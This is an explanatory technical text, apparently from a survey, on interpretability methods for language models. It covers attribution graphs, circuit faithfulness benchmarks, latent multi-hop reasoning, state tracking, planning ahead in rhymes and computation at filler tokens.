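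Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained the transcoders to match the real MLP outputs, with a penalty for active features. The largest version for Claude Haiku 3.5 had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

When the features replaced every MLP in a smaller, 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same for about half of the test prompts. That isn't accurate enough to study a particular answer, so the researchers correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They add error nodes for whatever the transcoder missed and freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their original values. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

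Freezing also makes the connections between features linear. The strength of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is:

edge = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the sum over every route between the two features through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If s has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, the edge is 2. All the edges into a feature add up to its total input, which determines whether it becomes active.

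Ameisen and colleagues used the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so they keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour. They then group similar features by hand. For example, three features respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts, but all that matters here is that the word starts with D. The simplified graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for its first letter, and from there to features for saying "DAG".

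The graph is a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers set a group of features to the negative of its original value and check whether the later groups change as predicted. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for a word also suppressed those for its initial. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA".

Some of these checks are less independent than they seem. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects below that layer match the graph automatically. They give more weight to changes in the model's output.

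### What the frozen attention hides

As the Aunt Sally and multiple-choice prompts illustrated, the graph shows what information attention heads moved, but not why they attended where they did. In the graph for the acronym example, "National" had almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph leaves out. The interventions don't capture this effect either, because they also keep the attention patterns fixed. QK attribution partly explains where heads attend.

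A graph also includes only active features, although a model's answer may depend on a feature that stayed inactive. In Claude Haiku 3.5, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them, so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan would not include them. The researchers found them by comparing that question with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

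### When the replacement computes differently

Error nodes have no inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches them. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters in a request for malicious software, which Claude Haiku 3.5 refused to write. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

A transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs with very small errors and still compute them by a different method. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, gives an example using absolute value. Two neurons can compute the absolute value of a number exactly, one for positive numbers and one for negative ones. A transcoder could produce the same outputs with an additional feature for one common number, and its graph would then show a special case that the model does not have.

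Cross-layer transcoders can hide the intermediate steps of a computation. Suppose a model derives B from A in one layer and C from B in a later one. A cross-layer feature for A can write the outputs for both steps directly, with no feature for B. This uses fewer active features, so the training penalty favours it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical model with a known circuit, where the transcoder turned chains of several steps into sums of single steps. Preliminary evidence suggests that something similar happens in real language models.

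In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. The average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with the separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer ones. The shorter graph is easier to read and may have removed only repetition, but readers can't tell from its length how many steps the model took.

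Longer chains are also less reliable. Ameisen and colleagues changed an activation in both the corrected replacement and the real model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects of removing the earlier feature.

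### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on a single prompt. A joint review by five research groups, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, compares it to an execution trace, the record of one run of a program. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. The review also cites other researchers' evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead contain separate features for combinations of inputs, perhaps because transcoders break up the geometry.

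Comparing graphs across prompts is difficult because the features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. Two graphs can therefore look different even when the model does much the same thing.

A circuit found by averaging over many prompts avoids this problem, but it may still apply only to the task used to find it. The indirect-object circuit depends on detecting a repeated name, so Wang and colleagues made both names repeat by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something away. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent on the original sentences. Adding a third "John" instead of a second "Mary" lowered the error rate to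 0.4 per cent.

The researchers had used the circuit to correctly predict a weakness, which is good evidence that it captures something real. But in the new sentences, the heads that steer attention away from "John" also attended to the second "Mary", which the original sentences did not contain. The researchers could not fully explain how the model handled the new sentences.

### How often the methods work

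Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published, such as how the model gets from Dallas to Austin or finds a rhyme, are among these successes. They say that even in these cases, the explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Other groups have since built their own versions. According to the joint review, these produced generally sensible graphs on small models such as Gemma-2-2B and reproduced many of the original findings. In many other cases, error nodes blocked the important part. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, meaning roughly 80 per cent of the influence from input to output passes through features rather than error nodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method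 to a model that also reads images, but still relied on human experts to derive the final circuits.

For circuits made of heads and MLPs, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark with four tasks. They measure how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves when they patch everything outside it with activations from another prompt:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

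Each term is a logit difference, and "nothing" means every component is patched. In the first table, the full model has a difference of 4 and patching everything gives −4. A circuit that reaches 2 therefore has a faithfulness of 6/8, or 0.75. The benchmark averages the distance from a perfect score of 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower results are better.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Indirect objects, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
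|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Real patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it, since it is so slow. They also note that the effects of removing connections separately may not predict the effect of removing many together, and self-repair gives a reason to expect this. Integrated gradients did best on average. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, later improved on the earlier methods in several of the benchmark's tests, partly by favouring connections whose scores stayed consistent when they resampled the data.

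A second part of the benchmark tested whether researchers could locate a particular concept, such as the carried digit in an addition. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than raw neurons. The benchmark did not include transcoders in this test, but the result is a reason not to assume that learned features are always the right units.

A circuit with high faithfulness reproduces the model's behaviour under one kind of patching, but it may not be the right circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four circuit-finding methods on fourteen tasks with different random seeds, producing 1,680 circuits. It then compared circuits of the same size from the same method on held-out data. In some cases, choosing by faithfulness meant picking a worse circuit than one the method had already found. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scores circuits on six kinds of test because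 the ranking of methods by faithfulness alone can change with how the researcher removes the other components. One of the six tests checks whether a method finds the same circuit again in a different sample of the data.

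## Several reasoning steps within one forward pass

Completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model that has to answer immediately must combine them in a single forward pass, unless it has memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Researchers call each fact a hop. Texas, which links the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer, is the bridge entity.

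### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 3.5 this prompt and drew an attribution graph of how it arrived at "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model name a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to produce "Austin". But the graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to work out the answer through Texas and retrieve it directly at the same time.

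To check the graph, they suppressed groups of features in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said Dallas, so the shortcut remained available, but it was too weak to keep the answer at "Austin". Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

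This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. It doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers pushed the features well outside their usual range.

### Ruling out memorised pairs

Dallas and Austin appear together in so many texts that a correct answer alone is weak evidence of how a model found it. Most studies therefore try to use questions that a model can't answer from memory. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) wrote 82,020 two-hop questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and tested each model on versions with a part missing. They dropped the question for any model that still completed "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono".

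In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues studied questions like which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data. The best models could combine the facts they had learned about 80 per cent of the time when the bridge entity, which links the two facts, was a country, but only 5 per cent of the time when it was a year, as in the Johansson question.

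Another way to rule out memorised pairs is to invent the facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked two-hop questions about them. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The failures may therefore have more to do with how models store facts learned during fine-tuning than with two-step reasoning in general.

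### When the first hop comes too late

A model can store the facts that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that he married Yoko Ono, and still give the wrong answer when asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". It has to identify Lennon before it can retrieve his spouse. Suppose a 32-layer model can retrieve facts about Lennon's marriage only in layers 5 to 15, but "John Lennon" first appears in the residual stream at layer 20. Later layers can't send information back to earlier ones within a forward pass, so the name appears too late for the model to retrieve his spouse.

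Biran and colleagues looked for this problem in six models from 2023 and 2024. They used Patchscopes, which inserts a stream vector into a second prompt and has the model describe it in words. The second prompt lists a few names with descriptions, such as "Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", and ends in a placeholder, which the vector replaces. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the vector contained information about him in some form.

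The table gives the average layer at which the bridge entity first became readable at the end of "Imagine" (or its equivalent), and the average layer at which the correct answer first became readable at the last token. The models had learned both facts for every question they got wrong.

| Model | Its answer | Bridge entity | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B (32 layers) | right | 8.9 | 13.5 |
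| | wrong | 11.9 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80 layers) | right | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| | wrong | 29.2 | 35.9 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40 layers) | right | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| | wrong | 7.4 | 16.9 |

Both LLaMA 3 models fit the explanation, since the bridge entity appeared later when they answered wrongly. LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B do not fit it, so a late first hop can't be the only cause of failure.

Back-patching tests this more directly by letting the model attempt the second hop again. Biran and colleagues saved the vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position and ran the rest of the model again. In the example above, they might move the vector from layer 20 to layer 5, so that "John Lennon" is present when the model reaches the layers that store facts about his marriage. This corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

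Those percentages are an upper limit, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, and nobody knows in advance which to use. Some corrections may also have come from disturbing a wrong answer rather than from the extra layers.

The model also has to move the bridge entity to the last token, which in these models happened mostly in the middle layers. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) uses questions in several languages to look for the attention heads that move it. In one case, a vector from a Korean question made the model write the bridge entity, "Australia", in English. But the vector came from the whole layer, so this result doesn't show that the head being studied moved the entity.

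### Why the upper layers lack the fact

Back-patching suggests that some facts are available only in the lower layers. To study how this happens, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and a large set of two-hop questions. They left 5 per cent of the facts out of the questions, so these facts appeared in training only on their own. The model eventually learned to answer new questions that had one of these facts as the first hop, but it stayed near chance when the fact was the second hop, even though it had learned the fact itself.

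This happens because, when the model learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only have to turn that answer into an output. The upper layers never learn to look up the fact themselves, which they would need to do if it were the second hop. Zhang and colleagues tested this by trying to predict the final layer from layer 5 with a linear map. This worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers have more to do.

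They then made the model run the same four layers twice, so that facts learned for the first pass were also available in the second. Accuracy on questions whose second hop was a left-out fact rose to 97 per cent, and was 79 per cent in a version with real facts from Wikidata. Large models are trained on many facts in varied contexts and may learn some of them at several depths, which could be why they sometimes succeed without repeating layers.

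### Answers that appear before the bridge

The explanation so far assumes that a model finishes one hop before it starts the next. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Layer-Order Inversion*, 2026) found that this often looks wrong for longer questions. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. On two-hop questions, Llama 3's bridge entity first became readable at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer became readable at the last token at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

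Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, sometimes including the answer, and that attention in later layers selects from them. The early answer would then be a tentative guess. Because the questions were about real facts, the early answer may also be a memorised association, like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

Patchscopes could be exaggerating the effect, because the model processes the vector through further layers after it goes into the second prompt, and these might complete a step that the original run had only begun. But the result is still a reason not to assume that the model computed the words in the order they become readable.

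### What recent models can do

Training on ordinary text seems to produce this ability slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with a question whose prompt included all the necessary facts: three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, began to do better, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

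The largest commercial models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required them to answer without writing any reasoning. The facts in each question were largely unrelated, and there were so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5 per cent. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7 per cent of two-hop questions and 3.9 per cent of three-hop questions right.

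| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, added after the question. They contain nothing useful, but they give the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. They don't increase the number of layers a computation can pass through in sequence. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

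Missing knowledge explains few of the errors. Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, yet it knew 99.7 per cent of the individual facts and got 96.8 per cent of the questions right when it could reason in writing. The Gemini results are less certain because Google doesn't let users switch the model's reasoning off. Greenblatt counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, and estimated a bit less than a 10 per cent chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

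Models are better at recalling several separate facts than at using one fact to find the next. Opus 4.5 answered 85.7 per cent of questions correctly when it had to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, but only 7.3 per cent when it had to name the element whose atomic number was a similar sum. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89 and 36 per cent on the same two tasks. A model can look up both numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum.

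OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since gone further. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) compared it with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written questions. In one group, the model had to find the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Each version of the question described the city less directly than the one before.

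| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the same, but the river is the longest one through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, but Ulm is Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when at least one needs a fairly rare fact, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was informal, and the model may have skipped some of the steps. Astra is a looped transformer, and Subramani suspects that looping helps because the model has several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' results from running the same layers twice, but comparing Astra with Sol can't separate the effect of looping from that of other differences between the two models.

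### Eight moves in three rounds

Some tasks take many steps, but the steps don't all have to be done one after another. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC. Move S swaps the first two cups, and move T swaps the last two. After the eight moves S, T, S, S, T, T, S, T, the order is CAB. Combining the moves from left to right takes seven steps, each of which depends on the previous result.

It takes only three rounds to combine neighbouring moves in pairs:

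| Round | Moves left to combine |
|---|---|
| Start | S, T, S, S, T, T, S, T |
| 1 | first cup to the end; no change; no change; first cup to the end |
| 2 | first cup to the end; first cup to the end |
| 3 | first cup to the end, twice |

Moving the first cup to the end twice turns ABC into BCA and then into CAB, the same result as before. There are still seven combinations, but those in the same round can happen at the same time. This works because rearrangements, or permutations, are associative, so we can combine any neighbours first as long as we keep the moves in order. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so 100 moves take seven rounds instead of 99 steps.

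A transformer could carry out one round per layer. Let h(t, l) be the combined move stored at position t after layer l:

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l−1), followed by h(t, l−1)

Position 8 reads from position 7 in the first layer, from position 6 in the second and from position 4 in the third. It then has the result of all eight moves.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested whether trained models do this. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. They then changed the first permutation in a sequence and used activation patching to see how far its effect had spread along the sequence at each layer. The effect should move one position further per layer if a model combines permutations one at a time, while the distance should double with each layer if it combines them in pairs.

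The distance roughly doubled, and the number of positions where a probe could read the correct arrangement also grew roughly exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues found no sign that any model worked through the sequence one permutation at a time.

Some of the models also used a shortcut based on whether the total number of swaps is even or odd. Any given rearrangement can be reached only by an even number of swaps or only by an odd number. The cup example has eight swaps, which rules out three of the six possible orders and leaves ABC, BCA and CAB. A model can compute whether the total is even or odd in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. These models did so first, using early heads that attended to the odd permutations. They then chose among the remaining orders by combining permutations with a method similar to the pairwise one.

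Changing only the order of the training data could determine whether a model learned the shortcut. Models that didn't learn it generally did better on sequences longer than those in training. Li and colleagues caution that the patterns they found are consistent with pairwise combination but don't prove that the models use exactly that method. They also leave open whether language models track events in ordinary text this way.

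### Searching a graph

Pairwise combination can also help a model search for a route. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to name the next node on a route, given a start, a goal and a list of one-way connections between numbered nodes. The models had to look ahead within a single forward pass to avoid a dead end.

The researchers changed individual attention weights and inputs to work out what successful models did. For each node, the model stores a set of nodes reachable from it. If the set for node 1 is {1, 2, 3} and the set for node 3 is {3, 4, 5}, merging them shows that nodes 4 and 5 are also reachable from node 1. Each layer merges more sets, so the distance covered can double every layer. The trained models often merged smaller sets than they could have, because they had more layers than they needed.

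Whether a model learned this method depended heavily on its training examples. Randomly generated graphs usually require looking only one or two steps ahead, and models trained on them failed when they had to look further. Models trained on an even mix of distances became almost perfect, but a model trained on distances of up to 12 steps could handle only 13 and 14 beyond that.

Graph size was a harder limit. As graphs grew, fewer training runs of an eight-layer model succeeded, and making the model larger didn't reliably help. Letting the model write out the search one node at a time reduced the number of layers it needed, but it still struggled on larger graphs. All of these models were tiny, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

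The architecture itself permits much longer searches. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look ahead this many steps:

look-ahead = 1 + 2^(k−3)

Three layers are enough for 2 steps, six for 9 and ten for 129. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. A narrower proof shows that a two-layer model trained on carefully chosen examples learns depth-first search and can then search graphs it has not seen before. In depth-first search, the model writes down each node it visits and goes back when it reaches a dead end.

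Memorised connections are as much of a problem here as memorised pairs are in two-hop questions. Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, trained five-layer models on small pieces of one larger graph. A model found the route from node 4 to node 7 by merging the connections 4–5 and 5–7 from the prompt, as it should. But the models had also memorised much of the larger graph, and some of their routes used connections that were in that graph but not in the prompt.

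## How generated tokens carry a computation forward

A model that writes out its working doesn't have to finish a calculation in one forward pass. Each token it writes starts another pass, so the longest possible chain of dependent steps grows with the text.

### What survives from one token to the next

The KV cache survives from one generated token to the next, so the model keeps some internal state as well as the text, although people sometimes describe generation as if only the text remained. When a model has read "Paris is in" and picked "France", the next pass can still read the stored results for the three earlier words, and those results may include conclusions that appear nowhere in the text.

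The model discards the final vector at "in" and the probabilities computed from it, such as 72 per cent for "France" and 27 per cent for "Europe". The cache may hold traces of both candidates, but the model filled it before the random draw between them, so only the sampled token records the result.

If the cache were lost, the model could recompute the same keys and values from the same text, apart from rounding differences. In ordinary use, then, the cache stores the results of earlier computation but contains no information that the text and the model's weights don't already determine.

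### The parity of five bits

The parity of a row of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 it is 1, since there are three ones. A model that writes intermediate results can go through the bits one at a time, changing its last result whenever the next bit is 1:

| Step | Bit | Last result | New result, which the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
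| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every row applies the same simple rule to two bits. The model needs only enough layers to compute one row, because each result returns to the first layer as a token.

A model that has to answer immediately can use this procedure only if it has enough layers for all five steps. It could instead combine neighbouring bits in pairs, as with the cup moves, which takes three rounds for five bits. Alternatively, a single head could give each bit a weight of 0.2 and pass on the average, which is 0.6 here. An MLP would then have to map 0.2, 0.6 and 1 to "odd" and 0, 0.4 and 0.8 to "even". This mapping is easy for five bits, but with 100 bits the MLP would have to distinguish 0.50 from 0.51.

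Short parities therefore don't require written steps, and writing them can make the task harder. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers on rows of up to 32 bits. When the stream had only 32 dimensions, models that answered directly did better than models that wrote out the steps. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of finding the right bit at each step.

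### Iteration heads

With more dimensions, the models learned to find the right bit using two attention heads, one in each layer. Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. The model reads the bits and an end-of-input marker, then writes its results one by one.

In the example, the bits are at positions 1 to 5 and the marker is at position 6. The first two results are at positions 7 and 8. To write the third:

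1. The head in the first layer attends from position 8 to the marker and copies the marker's position, 6.
2. The first MLP works out which bit comes next: 8 − 6 + 1 = 3.
3. The head in the second layer attends to position 3 and copies the bit there, which is 1.
4. The second MLP combines this bit with the last result, which is also 1 and is already in the stream at position 8. The new result is 0.

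The model then writes 0 at position 9 and finds bit 4 by the same four steps. For rows of a given length, the attention patterns were practically identical whatever the bits were. The patterns show which bit the model reads next, but not how it uses that bit.

Cabannes and colleagues tested this division of labour by training a model to copy its input and then retraining only the second MLP on parity. The model reached 100 per cent accuracy, so the attention heads it had learned for copying also worked for parity. Removing all attention except these two routes did not lower accuracy, but blocking either route reduced it to near chance.

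The circuit also helped models learn new tasks faster. A model trained only on parity took about 1,000 passes through the training data to learn it. A model that spent its first 200 passes on another step-by-step task, multiplying and adding numbers, took fewer than 300 in total. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that code and mathematics in training data may help large models in a similar way, but they did not look for iteration heads in large models. Their small models also sometimes learned other solutions. Some attended only to every second bit, and a one-layer model, which has too few layers for this circuit, still learned to write correct steps.

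### Whether to call generation recurrent

Cabannes and colleagues describe transformers as stateless because they must output a running result as a token before they can update it again. This seems to conflict with the view that a transformer is a kind of RNN whose state is the KV cache.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a state. The cache is a state if the term covers anything inside the model that affects later steps. But a parity calculation has to apply the same operation to its running result repeatedly, and the cache doesn't allow this because no layer can read its own earlier output. Generation can reasonably be called recurrent, as long as this doesn't imply that a transformer can keep updating a hidden result indefinitely without writing intermediate results as tokens.

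### Planning a rhyme

The cache can still carry a decision forward over many tokens. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break, where features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model wrote any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word and then choose one that fitted both the rhyme and the meaning.

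These features were active only at the line break, so later tokens had to get the information from that position through attention. A reader of the text would see only a line break there.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the last word when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at any other token. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features contributed to the word "like", and when the researchers suppressed them, the model produced a transition that suited "habit" instead.

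To test this more widely, they added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended the line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases, often after rewriting the whole line. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it had originally written a line ending in "night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. In another poem, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

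Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or their transcoder may have had no features for the words it planned. The 70 per cent figure doesn't show which explanation is right, because it measures how the model responds to a plan the researchers supplied.

### Preparation or a useful by-product

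Features that a model computes to predict the next token can also help it predict later ones, even if it hasn't learned to prepare them for later use. For example, if a model detects that a sentence is about cooking in order to predict the next word, that information will also help with the word after it. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call such by-products breadcrumbs. They use "pre-caching" for computing features at one token because they will help later, even if they don't help with the next token.

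Ordinary training encourages both breadcrumbs and pre-caching. If the prediction at position 9 is wrong, training also adjusts the computation at position 3 that produced what position 9 read. Wu and colleagues blocked these adjustments, so the computation at each position was trained only to predict that position's next token. They call this myopic training. Later positions can still read whatever is at earlier ones, so a myopic model can have breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching.

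The first experiment used a task designed to require preparation, in which a two-layer model sometimes had to add up the sines of the last ten numbers. Ordinary models computed each sine when the number arrived, even though they might never need it. Their error was at most 0.1, while myopic models had an error of about 1, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's architecture and measured their average prediction error.

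| Model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens reduced the error by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 94 per cent of that reduction, so breadcrumbs alone can provide nearly all of the benefit in a model of this size. But in Pythia models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened as size increased from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so larger models may rely more on pre-caching.

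Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with errors of 2.53 and 3.29, perhaps partly because their myopic training is stricter. Wu and colleagues let later errors adjust the matrices that turn an earlier position's vector into keys and values, but Rofin and colleagues blocked this too. Probes could still read parts of speech and other simple grammar from the myopic models about as well as from ordinary ones.

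A third way for a model to acquire features that don't help predict the next token is what Rofin and colleagues call circuit sharing. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learned because it was useful at one position can also appear at positions where it isn't useful.

They then looked at Gemma 2 2B, which they lacked the resources to retrain. They removed individual features and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. They also trained a simple map from the residual stream to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The features with relatively large effects on later tokens tended to contribute less to these predictions. Being able to read a future token from a model's activations is therefore poor evidence that the model computed that information for later use.

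The rhyme experiments are stronger evidence of preparation, because changing the planned word changed the line. A feature for "rabbit" also seems to help little in predicting "His", the first word of that line. But the experiments can't show whether the feature developed because it helps predict later tokens or for some other reason. How far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models that generated strings from a grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models that searched for a path prepared for tokens much further ahead.

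### What filler tokens add

If a model can store useful results at a line break, it may also be able to store them at filler tokens, such as a row of dots. Pause tokens are special filler tokens that the model learns during training.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reported that small transformers could learn to use filler tokens on certain tasks, but that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from them on common benchmarks. By the end of 2025, some models benefited from filler without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45 to 51 per cent on fairly easy competition maths problems that it had to answer without written reasoning.

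Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on four-digit multiplication and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Arithmetic | With filler | Multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
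| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, rising from 61.7 to 91.7 per cent on arithmetic. That result is less certain because the researchers could not insert the filler into its answers themselves, and this may have affected which responses they scored.

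*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute at filler dots. One question asked for the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon. The logit lens tended to show the first number at the early dots and the second at later dots. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually readable but the sum was missing, so in those cases it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

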